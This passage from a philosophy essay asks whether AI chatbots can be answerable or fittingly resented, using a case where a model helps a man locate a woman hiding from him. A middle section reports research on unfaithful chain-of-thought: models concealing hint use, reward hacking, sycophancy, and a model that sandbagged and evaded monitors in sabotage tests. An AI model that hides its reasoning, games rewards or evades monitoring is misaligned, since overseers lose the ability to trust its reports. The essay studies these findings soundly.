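Joseph Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* makes the most direct argument that the model's explanation isn't an answer. Keshet holds that moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are similar. People can assess them as true, rude or immoral, but the model has no point of view from which to endorse or disavow them.

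Keshet extends this to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model may generate several explanations and pick the most frequent or the most consistent. He argues that it doesn't understand them as competing reasons or adopt one as its conclusion, because the same statistical process produces every step.

Keshet supports his view by describing models as learning to predict the next word of human text, with sampling (the random choice among likely words) happening only after training. This is out of date, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, where a model learns from text it has generated itself. The statistical description doesn't settle much either. The salesman's deliberation could be described as cells firing in patterns shaped by experience, and he would still have deliberated. Keshet allows that meaningful thoughts may be physical processes,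 so he needs to explain why a model's processes don't qualify. He says models lack grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for through sensing and acting, and that even models which also process images and sound remain poorly grounded. That could change as models improve, and it would be odd if the woman's right to an answer depended on how well the assistant could see.

His point about ownership is stronger. In the new conversation, the model calls the message its own only because the woman told it so. It would probably apologise just as readily for a message that a rival company's model had written, or that she had made up. If so, its apology isn't evidence that it stands behind anything. The man's old conversation at least contains the message, but a programmer could insert a message there that the model never wrote, and the model would probably defend or regret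 it in the same way.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, agrees with Keshet that commitments matter but thinks an AI system could have them. He borrows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that someone committed to a norm must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. A person can therefore be committed to honesty and still sometimes lie. Commitment in this sense is close to what answerability requires, because criticism can change what a committed person does.

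Fleig-Goldstein thinks that attempts to read beliefs from a model's activations have failed to generalise, and expects this to remain so for the foreseeable future. He therefore looks for the commitment in a capacity he calls meta-reflection, the ability to go on performing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change. A nurse who is committed to giving the right dose, and knows that she thinks badly at four in the morning, stops relying on memory and reads every label twice. If she were merely used to giving the right dose, she would carry on as before and make mistakes. He claims that this capacity, directed at a norm, is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that norm, and that a strong enough commitment makes a system accountable.

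This suggests an experiment on the courier case, in which researchers limit how much a model may write before it answers and see whether it compensates by asking the user more questions or refusing doubtful requests. A model that did so would be protecting people in hiding out of more than habit. It is less clear whether it would also be answerable. A chess program that searches fewer lines when memory runs short, but still plays as well as it can, seems to have the same capacity to pursue winning, yet nobody can argue with it about whether winning matters. Fleig-Goldstein's test may show that a system reliably pursues something without showing that it could give up the pursuit for a reason.

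### Partners in an argument

Other philosophers hold that answering is something people do together, so a model's inner workings matter less than its role in the exchange. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, starts from Jürgen Habermas's view that people who argue in good faith are trying to reach an understanding and are ready to revise the norms they act on. Monti argues that chatbots don't qualify as partners in such discussion because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on their own norms and reorienting themselves. He adds that chatbots can gradually change the words users use to think about their needs and wants.

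Chatbots have a known weakness that fits Monti's description. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently shifted toward answers users had suggested. If the woman tells the model that it wronged her, it agrees. If the man tells it in the old conversation that it did nothing wrong, it may agree with him too. The salesman's view must be able to change in reply to the daughter, but if it changed in reply to anyone at all, she couldn't be arguing with him.

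Fenoglio (2026) goes further in *Asymmetric Communication* and denies that any behaviour could make a model answerable. He relies on Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a practice in which people keep track of what the others are committed to and entitled to say. In exchanges with a language model, only the human does this. The person decides whether the model's words are correct or count as a reason, and people bear the consequences. In his view, even a model that reported its internal states reliably would not have made a commitment, because the criterion "is not behavioral but positional". Making a commitment requires being in a position where others can challenge you and you lose something if you can't reply.

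This means no experiment can refute his view, as he intends, but it is also a weakness. Suppose a stranger arrives from a country nobody has heard of, argues well, keeps her word and changes her mind when she should. Nobody has yet given her a position in our practices, but it would be absurd to say we can't ask her to justify herself. We would give her the position because of what she can do. If the same goes for machines, their capacities matter, and the experiments are relevant to whether we should give them a position too. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

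Brandom's account also bears on whether the woman should believe the model's explanation. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines can't be held responsible, this limits when their outputs can serve as reasons for belief. You can usually take a person's word for why she did something, partly because she answers for its truth. If nobody answers for the model's explanation, the woman's only reason to believe it is its fit with other evidence.

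### What written reasoning leaves out

The other evidence might come from the model itself. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it mentions what influenced the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the prompt contained sample questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option on new questions, but gave other reasons in their chains of thought.

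Later tests plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges using it. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a particular answer. Some hints exploited the model's tendency to agree, while others used a visual pattern, data attached to the question, or unethically obtained information. Young checked for acknowledgement in the cases where the hint changed the answer. Across 41,832 runs, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint and was only 35.5 percent for appeals to consistency. Young followed an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

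These percentages are uncertain because they depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three different ways, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 points, and for hints that invited agreement, the methods sometimes agreed little better than chance. The gap between reasoning and final answer is much larger than that. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but in only about 28.6 percent of the answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it. A more innocent explanation is that a short answer doesn't need to list everything that affected it. Either way, someone who sees only the answer, like the woman in the courier case, learns much less than she would from the trace.

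Some failures are worse than omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. But Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. If that holds more widely, a model's reasoning might be more informative about a stalker's stated purpose than about a nudge toward the right answer.

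A model can have reasons for its answer even if its explanation leaves out a cause. Some causes are not reasons. A model that picks the first option because the right answer usually comes first is like the shopper influenced by the lighting, since the pattern is no reason to believe anything. Deferring to somebody's opinion is a reason, though often a poor one. A model that defers to the user and then presents an independent argument has a reason but gives a different one, like the salesman with his story about leaks. The hint experiments therefore show that models report their reasons unreliably, but they also lend some support to the idea that models have reasons to report.

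*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short, remove steps or insert errors, and then check whether the outcome changes. If the model reaches the same conclusion after someone has corrupted its argument, the argument wasn't what led it there. How much the reasoning affects the outcome depends on how difficult the task is. Writing a two-line text from a courier is easy for a model, so any reasoning it wrote beforehand may have had little effect on the text.

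Reading a model's reasoning may also become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When pushed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules, and saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, it concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

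According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts worried more that Astra's "looped" design would become normal in the industry and lead to models whose reasoning no human can read. Nobody could then compare a model's later explanation with what it wrote at the time. We can't make that comparison with most people either, but we have other ways of finding out what they care about.

### Can a model look inside itself?

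The model writes the woman's explanation days after the original task, using the message and her description of what happened, so it isn't a chain of thought from that task. An outsider with the same text could also write an explanation. The model's explanation deserves more trust than the outsider's only if the model has information about itself that the outsider lacks.

There is some evidence that models have such knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and that it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In a study by Plunkett and colleagues, models learned to choose using randomly generated weights for different features of the options, and could then report those weights accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying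 Introspection From the Inside*, found that long training on a decision task can lead models to report their learned preferences correctly without being trained to report anything. They also traced which parts of the network contributed to the decisions and which to the reports, and found that the two were more alike in models whose reports were accurate. If this kind of tracing works outside a controlled setting, researchers could check whether a model's stated reason is related to the reason it acted on, without having to trust the model.

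There is weaker evidence that a model can inspect its network's current state. In experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to a Claude model's internal processing and asked whether it noticed anything, which it sometimes did. The paper requires a genuine report to be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and come from an internal representation of that state. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating its training. The same could be true of "I treated it as ordinary drafting", since many people have written that chatbots do this and their writing may be in the model's training data.

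Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the Claude result shows introspection in a strong sense. A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that someone has altered its internal state. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often misclassified these trials as tampering, even when explicitly told to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

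Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the models or better. When the labels no longer matched anything in the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. The models had probably been predicting the labels from the text rather than from knowledge of their own activations.

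But answerability doesn't require direct access to one's own mind. Singh and colleagues point out that, on some philosophical accounts, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others. Their criticism doesn't apply to that kind of self-knowledge, which is the only kind available to the model in the woman's new conversation. The activations that produced the message are gone, so at best the model can infer what would have led a model with its dispositions to write it. Binder's result suggests that a model might be better at this than an outsider, although so far the ability appears mainly after special training. Even from a good inference, she would learn about the assistant in general and not about what happened when the man made his request.

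### People invent reasons too

A defender of the model can reply that people would fail these standards too. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic 1977 review of the evidence describes a study in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. In choice-blindness studies, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began publishing in 2005, people picked which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for preferring the face they had just turned down.

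Nobody concludes that such people can't be asked for their reasons, so misreporting its own reasons can't be enough to make a model unanswerable. Anyone who relies only on the hint experiments to deny that models are answerable has to explain why the shoppers are answerable. Tigard notes that, if recent work on implicit bias is right, very few of us are moral agents in the robust sense he describes.

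But the comparison with the shopper shows only that someone can invent reasons and still be answerable. She is answerable because she has views about stockings and money that affect what she buys on other days. She is only wrong about why she chose one of several identical pairs. The evidence that models have such views is mixed. For example, a model's preference between two outcomes can depend on the order in which they are presented. If a model has no such views, its explanation isn't a mistaken report of its reasons, because it has no reasons to report.

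The reasons people invent also affect their later choices and give others something to hold them to. In later studies of choice blindness, people who had defended a choice they never made became more likely to make it afterwards. If the salesman invents a reason and tells the daughter that he was only worried about leaks, she can still ask him next month why he sold her neighbour a boiler that had been leaking for years.

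Something similar is possible on a small scale in the man's old conversation. Suppose someone argues that the woman's wish to stay hidden should have decided the matter, and the model concedes the point. The man then asks for a second message, this time to the woman's employer. If the model refuses because of what it conceded, and would not have conceded to a bad argument, the demand for reasons has affected something that controls its behavior. It would be fair to call that conversation answerable in a thin sense. Researchers could run this experiment today on any chatbot.

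But the concession goes no further. If the man opens a new conversation, the model has the same weights and no memory of the argument. The woman can persuade the model in every conversation she starts without changing the assistant he uses. The developer could read her complaint and retrain the model, but then the developer, rather than the model, would have considered her reasons.

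## Could it be fitting to resent an AI system?

Resentment is fitting only if it represents its target correctly, so it can be natural and useful without being fitting. The woman in the courier case may well be furious with the chatbot that helped her former partner look for her, and her anger may do some good, for instance by prompting the developer to retrain the model.

People easily get angry at machines. In *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes getting furious at a supermarket checkout that kept locking up until an attendant confirmed that the cart held no unpaid goods. Nobody concludes from such anger that the checkout deserves it. Showing that the anger is useful wouldn't show that it is deserved either, since parents often punish small children who don't deserve it, simply so that they will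 learn. Tollon (2022) points out in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that judging an emotion unfitting doesn't make it go away.

Tollon also separates two kinds of anger. Suppose your phone shows an error as you are ordering running shoes, and you miss the discount. It makes sense to be angry at the frustration, because the phone did frustrate your goal. But what he calls agential anger, which moves you to take revenge or lodge a complaint, would be absurd here, because you can't get even with a phone.

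Someone who says she was furious with a chatbot may therefore mean only that it got in her way. The woman, however, is angry that the model helped the man even though he had told it she was hiding from him. Like people who resent each other, she is complaining about how little she counted. Her resentment is a mistake if the model was incapable of regard for anyone.

### Regard that the model could have shown

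Tollon understands regard as the ability to take other people's interests into account and weigh them, and he holds that existing AI systems lack it. His claim about existing systems was easier to accept in 2022 than it is now. A language model can describe what the woman stands to lose, and in version C it may refuse on her account. Someone who denies that it has any regard for her must explain why neither the description nor the refusal amounts to weighing her interests.

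If a model's answers changed with a person's situation but not with the wording of the request, that person's interests would be affecting its conduct much as reasons affect ours. Experiments on other topics give mixed evidence. Models did worse work for harmful causes, but meaningless word fragments could also change how malicious their answers were.

Resentment may also include the thought that the offender could have acted with a better will. The model might have refused on another run, but a luckier random draw isn't a better will. The model could have acted with a better will only if it can respond to a fact like the woman's hiding. If it usually refuses such requests, it has that ability and failed to use it, like a driver who normally checks her mirror but didn't this time. If it never refuses them, it is more like the psychopath, and philosophers who disagree about whether it is fitting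 to resent him will disagree about the model too.

### A demand that someone can understand

Several philosophers think that blame is a kind of communication. Watson argued in his 1987 essay that to resent someone is, at least implicitly, to address a moral demand to them. This moral address makes sense only if the person can understand the demand. He saw the awkward consequence that someone so evil that moral demands mean nothing to him would no longer be a proper target of blame.

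Stephen Darwall developed the idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, explain it with his example of someone standing on your foot. You are entitled to demand that he move, so you don't have to persuade him that the world would be better if people didn't stand on each other's feet, or appeal to his fondness for you. When you make the demand, you claim authority over him and treat him as someone who can recognise that authority and act on it. He may refuse and still respect you, provided that he takes the demand seriously and gives you his honest reasons.

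Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), compares wrongdoing and blame to a conversation. A wrong is like an opening remark that expresses something about how the offender regards you. Blame is the reply, and the offender may continue with an apology or a defence.

A language model seems well suited to this sort of exchange. If the woman writes "You had no business helping him find me", it can explain what she is demanding, on what grounds, and what would make the demand unreasonable, which is more than many human offenders can do. But Darwall's condition concerns what moves the other party, and a model that agrees with whoever writes to it isn't recognising anybody's authority. Suppose the model refuses the man's request in version C, and he replies that it has no business judging him. If it concedes the woman's point but stands by its refusal to the man, that is some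 evidence that the validity of a demand makes a difference to it.

Cargile Williams sets a higher standard, on which the participant attitude is appropriate only where both parties can reason with each other and can contest and reshape the norms that bind them. ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, could only imitate this. But it did express patterns of valuing, even without good or ill will behind them, so Cargile Williams suggests a third attitude between the objective and the participant ones. We would react to a machine somewhat as we react to a work of art or a video game, with real approval or disapproval of the values it expresses, but without holding it responsible. That describes many people's dealings with chatbots well, and a reader can find a novel cruel without misunderstanding what a novel is. But the woman may well complain to the chatbot itself, which readers don't do with novels.

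Resentment doesn't obviously require that its target can understand a demand. You can resent someone for years without telling him, or resent a man who has since died. Defenders of moral address reply that such resentment still has the form of a demand, even though nobody will receive it. That is plausible for the dead man, who could have understood the demand when he acted. The reply also implies that, for resentment of the model to be fitting, the model must have been able to understand the demand when it wrote the message, and that what it makes of her complaint afterwards matters less.

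### Does the target have to feel anything?

Many people's first objection to resenting a chatbot is that it feels nothing. Whether this makes resentment unfitting depends on what resentment represents. If Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that the offender deserves to suffer, it can't fit anything incapable of suffering. If Graham is right that resentment represents only the violation of a requirement of respect, the chatbot's lack of feeling doesn't in itself make resentment unfitting, and the question is whether such requirements apply to the chatbot at all.

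Resenting an AI system might be unfitting if the system can't feel guilt. Strawson doubted that anyone could be capable of resentment but not of guilt, and many of his successors treat the capacity for guilt as part of being a responsible agent. On such a view, to resent someone is to call on them to feel toward themselves something like what you feel toward them. A model can write that it feels terrible, but if nothing is painful to it, it can't feel the guilt that resentment calls for.

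A third reason is that moral understanding may depend on feeling. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", which lack autonomy and cannot respond to reasons because they aren't sentient. On this kind of view, the model's descriptions of fear are like a colour-blind person's descriptions of red, accurate but second-hand. But a colour-blind driver knows when to stop because he can see which lamp is lit, and we would rightly blame him for driving through a red light. The woman needed the model to treat her fear as a reason to refuse. It isn't clear that it had to know what fear is like to do that.

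Some philosophers deny that feeling is required. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they have no capacity for feelings, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they can. If he is right, a machine might have guilt in some sense without its being painful. It would have to represent itself as having done wrong and be moved by this to make amends and act differently. Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, goes further, holding that functionally sophisticated AI systems could be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes, such as love, without being conscious. He aims to show that we might owe such systems moral concern, and his conclusion about love doesn't automatically carry over to resentment, since we love babies but don't resent them.

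We also resent organisations. A man whose insurer rejects his claim with a form letter may resent the company, which has no feelings, without having any particular employee in mind. One could say that he really resents its managers, or that only its employees could feel its regret. But people often say that a company treated them with contempt even when every employee they spoke to was kind. If that can be true, resentment doesn't require a target that feels anything itself. Still, a company, unlike a model, contains people who can understand the complaint and be ashamed of it.

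If an AI system has no feelings, resenting it is unfitting only on some accounts of resentment, and these accounts are controversial for reasons unrelated to machines. Shoemaker's condition for fitting resentment is empathy, which doesn't strictly require feeling what others feel, so an unfeeling machine could in principle meet it. Whether there is any point in blaming something that blame can't hurt is a separate question.

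### Reproaching something with no memory

When you reproach a friend for what she said last week, you assume she is the person who said it. The woman can't assume this about the model, because she is writing to it in a new conversation. The old conversation belongs to the man, so although she has the best claim to reproach the model, she can't do so in the only place with a record of what it did.

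Loss of memory doesn't by itself make resentment unfitting. If a drunk insults you at a wedding and remembers nothing in the morning, you may still resent him, and he can take your word for what happened and be ashamed. He can do so because everything else about him has carried over, including whatever in him prompted the insult. The model's weights and role carry over in a similar way, unless the developer has since replaced the model. But the drunk will remember the reproach and may drink less at the next wedding, while the reproach won't change how the model handles its next request.

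A change of model is mainly a problem for resentment understood as moral address, since a demand is supposed to reach someone and stay with them. Resentment understood as a response to what someone did can still be fitting after the offender dies, so a change of model would not make it unfitting either.

### Shoemaker and the joke

Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, argues that there is no list of conditions for being blameworthy, so we can't settle the question by checking whether a machine meets them. If there were such a list and it included free choice, and no machine could make free choices, we could exclude machines on principle.

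Shoemaker starts with humour. People laugh at satire, at silly walks, and at six-year-old boys laughing at a ketchup bottle that makes a rude noise. Theorists have tried to say what funny things have in common besides amusing us. One theory is that they are all incongruous, but a Dalí painting is incongruous too, and it usually baffles people. He concludes that for something to be funny is just for it to merit amusement. A comedian isn't funny simply because enough people laugh at him, since we can sensibly say that they are all wrong.

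He treats blameworthiness in the same way. A person is blameworthy, in the accountability sense, if and only if, and because, she merits anger. He writes about anger and not resentment because many philosophers now define resentment as including a judgment that its target has done wrong, which would take for granted the view he is attacking. He rejects the usual rival view, that people are blameworthy for bad things they do knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control. A workman who throws slats off a roof without looking and narrowly misses you merits anger, though he didn't know that he was endangering anybody. So does a man who laughs in the cinema whenever a woman on screen is beaten, though he didn't choose to find it funny. A person can also meet the rival view's conditions without being blameworthy, as when the Nazis force a mother to choose which of her children will die.

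Moral ignorance doesn't reliably excuse people either. Shoemaker and David Faraci asked people to rate the blameworthiness of JoJo, a dictator's son whose upbringing left him unable to see that cruelty is wrong. On a seven-point scale, he scored about 5, while a comparison character without his excuse scored about 6. Shoemaker notes that the participants may not have had the accountability sense of blame in mind. But if it is fitting to be angry with JoJo, anyone who rules out resenting a chatbot on the grounds that it doesn't understand morality needs to find some other difference between them.

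Shoemaker rejects the obvious reply that JoJo is an agent and the chatbot isn't. In a footnote, he says that whether a feature of someone is agential, or merely psychological like the ability to recognise faces, itself depends on our fitting responses. So we can't first establish which things are agents, independently of those responses, and then restrict our anger to them. On his theory, it would be a mistake to exclude machines simply because they are machines.

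Under his theory, anger at a particular machine can still be unfitting. In any single case, anger is fitting because of some real feature of the target, usually the poor quality of its will. Someone who accidentally bumps into you and makes you spill your milk merits no more anger than the wind would. If a chatbot has no will, anger at it is also unfitting. But someone has to show that the chatbot has no will, and calling it "only a program" doesn't show that.

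Heyndels and De Mesel, in *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, ask what would follow if our sense of anger were different, so that the conduct of severely mentally ill people angered us as insults do. If these people would then be blameworthy, blameworthiness just follows whatever makes people angry, a view Shoemaker rejects. If they wouldn't be, what merits anger stays the same however our responses change, and it is hard to see in what sense it depends on those responses.

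Children who grow up with chatbots may come to resent them as they resent each other. On one view, their resentment would make the chatbots blameworthy. *Could a robot flirt?* contains a similar view of autonomy, on which machines count as autonomous when members of the moral community adopt reactive attitudes in response to the machines' actions. This seems wrong for blame, because a company could then make its product blameworthy by giving it a sad voice and a pair of eyes, without changing how the product treats people.

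The other option is to say that those children could still be mistaken. That is surely right, but it requires an account of what they would be mistaken about. Shoemaker can answer that some people have a better developed sense of anger than others, as a wine waiter has a better palate than a diner. But people have had little practice at being angry with AI systems, so probably nobody yet has a well-developed sense of when that anger is fitting.

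Heyndels and De Mesel suggest that Shoemaker could escape by adopting McKenna's view, on which being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other. Shoemaker reports that, for McKenna, being a responsible agent partly consists in having some skill at holding people responsible. This gives us something more definite to look for in a machine. Writing good complaints for users isn't enough, just as a solicitor's letter doesn't show that the solicitor is angry. A model would have to hold people to demands on its own behalf, even when they would prefer that it didn't, and accept the same demands itself. A model that refuses the man and tells him why does something like this, though it may stop as soon as he opens another conversation.

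### Is the objective attitude enough?

Tollon argues that we are justified in taking the objective attitude toward today's AI systems because they aren't responsible in any of the three senses. They care about nothing, so their acts don't express a character, and any values they "stand for" come from their designers. They can explain how they work, but they make no judgments that they could justify. And they aren't accountable, because they can't weigh anyone's interests or take the point of view of someone they have harmed.

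Tollon compares AI systems with psychopaths. Following Shoemaker, he exempts psychopaths from accountability but not from contempt, whereas he exempts AI systems from both. The further exemption from contempt depends entirely on the claim that machines care about nothing. A defender of blame could use the account of indifference that Altehenger, Menges and Schulte apply to their self-driving taxi to resist this step.

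Tollon's case on accountability is better. He says that AI systems are incapable of any form of perspective. He notes that this raises the question of consciousness, but thinks it is enough for his purposes that no AI system is conscious yet. If taking a perspective requires having experiences, his argument works for any system without them. But he needs a further argument if it requires only working out what things are like for somebody else and acting accordingly, because language models do at least the working out, often rather well.

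Tollon is also concerned about people who have been harmed and find that there is nobody to be angry with. A bystander who sees a car hit a pedestrian will be angry with the driver, and then discover that there is no driver. People who have been wronged make sense of what happened partly by adjusting their resentment as they learn more about who did it and why, but the bystander has no one to learn about. The woman is better off in this respect, because the man intended to find her and it is plainly fitting to resent him, whatever we decide about the machine.

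### What an algorithm's errors show

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) build on Strawson's account of resentment and indignation to explain precisely how a program could show people too little regard. They argue that whether a decision-maker is fair depends on its relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes those groups end up with. This concern is part of its utility function, the numbers that represent how good or bad it takes each result to be. Its attitudes to error reveal this concern especially clearly.

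Suppose an algorithm advises judges whether to jail a defendant before trial, and estimates a probability *p* that he will commit a crime if released. Let *a* be the harm it assigns to jailing a harmless person and *b* the harm it assigns to releasing a dangerous one. If it minimizes expected harm, it recommends jail when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, it recommends jail above 50 percent. If *a* is three times *b*, it recommends jail only above 75 percent. Now suppose it uses equal values for defendants from one ethnic group and the three-to-one ratio for everyone else. It then recommends jailing members of that group on weaker evidence, because it gives less weight to wrongly jailing them.

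Jail rates alone wouldn't show whether the algorithm gave some defendants' freedom less weight than others'. The rates might differ between the groups even if the weights were the same, and they might be equal even if the weights differed. A defendant who learned that his freedom had been given less weight would have the sort of complaint Strawson described, since the injury came from how little his freedom counted.

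It is a separate question whether the defendant should resent the algorithm or the people behind it. If an engineer typed in the two ratios, the lack of concern is the engineer's, and the algorithm only carries it out. But a system may learn its weights from thousands of past decisions by judges, none of whom would recognise the attitude as their own. The algorithm may then be the only thing that has the attitude in the form that harmed the defendant. Someone who thinks resentment requires a capacity to understand the complaint will still say it can't be fitting here. Babic and Johnson King's account makes a strong case that a program can give people too little weight, but that makes resentment fitting only if resentment requires nothing more.

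We can apply the same arithmetic to the courier message. Let *p* be the probability that the user is hunting someone, *c* the harm of refusing an honest user and *w* the harm of helping a hunter. A model that weighed these harms would refuse when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *w*). In version A, the man has told the model what he is doing, so *p* is close to 1. A model that still writes the message either gives the woman almost no weight or isn't weighing the harms at all. In version B, *p* is small, but the model may still have reason to refuse. If it treated helping a hunter as 999 times worse than turning away a courier, it should refuse, or at least ask a question, whenever more than one such request in a thousand was a lie. How much the lie excuses the model therefore depends partly on how common such lies are.

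This is a useful way to think about what concern for the woman would require. But a language model contains no explicit list of how bad each outcome would be, and if some models switch between several rankings, a single utility function won't describe them.

### Thanking the toaster

Van der Rijt and colleagues object to treating chatbots as moral interlocutors at all, because they think people who do so fail to respect themselves. Their argument relies on the reciprocity in Darwall's account. When I acknowledge that you can make demands on me, I lose nothing, because you acknowledge that I can make demands on you. If I acknowledge this of something that can't do the same for me, I place myself beneath it.

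Their example is Incitatus, the horse that Caligula supposedly wanted to make consul. Senators who had to listen respectfully to the horse's "opinions" would be humiliated, even though the horse had done nothing to them. Nobody could mistake Incitatus for a colleague, but chatbots are so good at producing the signs of respect that people respond in kind without noticing. Thanking a toaster as a joke is harmless, but it would be different if somebody insisted that you thank it and sound sincere.

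Van der Rijt and colleagues discuss complaints. Someone who complains to a train company wants a refund, but also wants the company to acknowledge that it wronged her. A chatbot can arrange the refund and produce the words "I'm very sorry that this happened", but there is nobody there to be sorry. A human helpdesk worker may be just as unhelpful, but can at least recognise that the complaint is justified.

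On this argument, the woman shouldn't address her reproach to the chatbot, since she would be asking for recognition from something that can't give it. That is good advice if chatbots lack moral capacities, which van der Rijt and colleagues take to be by far the dominant view. They add that current chatbots don't even meet the lower standard that Altehenger and colleagues set for blaming machines. The objection can't show that resentment of chatbots is unfitting, because it depends on chatbots lacking whatever would make resentment fitting. But it does explain why mistakenly resenting a chatbot might matter morally, beyond involving a false belief.

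Even granting the assumption, it is hard to see all such mistakes as failures of self-respect. The senators knew that Incitatus was a horse. When a company hides that its helpdesk is automated, someone who complains to it has made an honest mistake, and if anyone has shown disrespect, it is the company. Reproaching a machine is also different from giving it too much authority. A person who takes a chatbot's advice on her marriage lets it tell her what to do, whereas the woman is telling the chatbot what it should have done. She may overestimate its ability to understand her, but she hardly ranks herself below it.

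Taylor (2019), in *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation*, argues that justified resentment is important for preserving human dignity, partly because it deters injury and creates solidarity. This is compatible with van der Rijt and colleagues' view as long as the resentment has a proper target. The woman stands up for herself by resenting the man, and perhaps by resenting a developer that could easily have prevented what happened. If the developer directs her to a chatbot that apologises eloquently but passes nothing on to anyone, it deprives her of a chance to stand up for herself in that way.

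### Indignation on the woman's behalf

A friend who hears what happened to the woman may be indignant with the model. Tollon groups resentment and indignation together as agential anger, and both concern whether the model gave the woman too little regard. If the model had no regard to give, the friend's indignation is as mistaken as the woman's resentment. But the two attitudes differ in other ways that matter more with an AI system than with a person.

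The woman's resentment gives her a claim to an explanation and an apology, and it is up to her whether to forgive the offender. Much of the awkwardness of her resentment comes from these steps, because they require her to address something that didn't write the message, doesn't remember it and may agree with whatever she says. Her friend can't forgive the model on her behalf and doesn't need anything from it. Indignation doesn't have to be expressed to its target, so the friend can think that the model treated the woman badly and take the matter up with the developer. The friend also doesn't ask the model for recognition, so the objection about self-respect has much less force against indignation than against a personal reproach.

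The friend's indignation is also better evidence that people can feel more than frustration toward a machine. When your phone fails, you are angry and I am merely sympathetic, because it was your goal that the phone frustrated. The chatbot didn't frustrate any goal of the friend's. If the friend is nevertheless angry with the model itself, and stays angry after learning how it works, the anger concerns how the model treated someone else. (It could still be anger at the man or the developer that has settled on the nearest object, and people who feel it may not be able to tell.)

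The sister has her own complaint, because the message was a lie addressed to her and designed to make her betray someone she loves. In version A, the model had every reason to know that, since deception was the whole point of the request. Other people can be indignant on the woman's behalf, but the sister can also resent the man and the model for using her. If a model can wrong anyone in the accountability sense, it wronged both the woman and her sister.

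## Is there any point in blaming a system that cannot be hurt by it?

Blaming someone can be pointless even when they deserve it. If a man has insulted waiters for fifty years, his family may sensibly have stopped mentioning it. Blame can also be useful when nobody deserves it. So whether an AI system deserves blame is a separate question from whether there is any point in blaming it.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that blaming AI systems can make sense even if no machine is ever blameworthy. They begin with the philosopher Christian List's proposal that AI systems doing high-stakes work might need assets or insurance to pay fines and compensation. List leaves out blame, which plays a far larger part in everyday moral life than fines do. Altehenger and Menges ask what good blame does among human beings, and then how much of that good remains when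 the target is a machine. They count both silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone online as blame, so the word covers much more here than the attributability blame that Altehenger and colleagues defended for the self-driving taxi.

### Payback and correction

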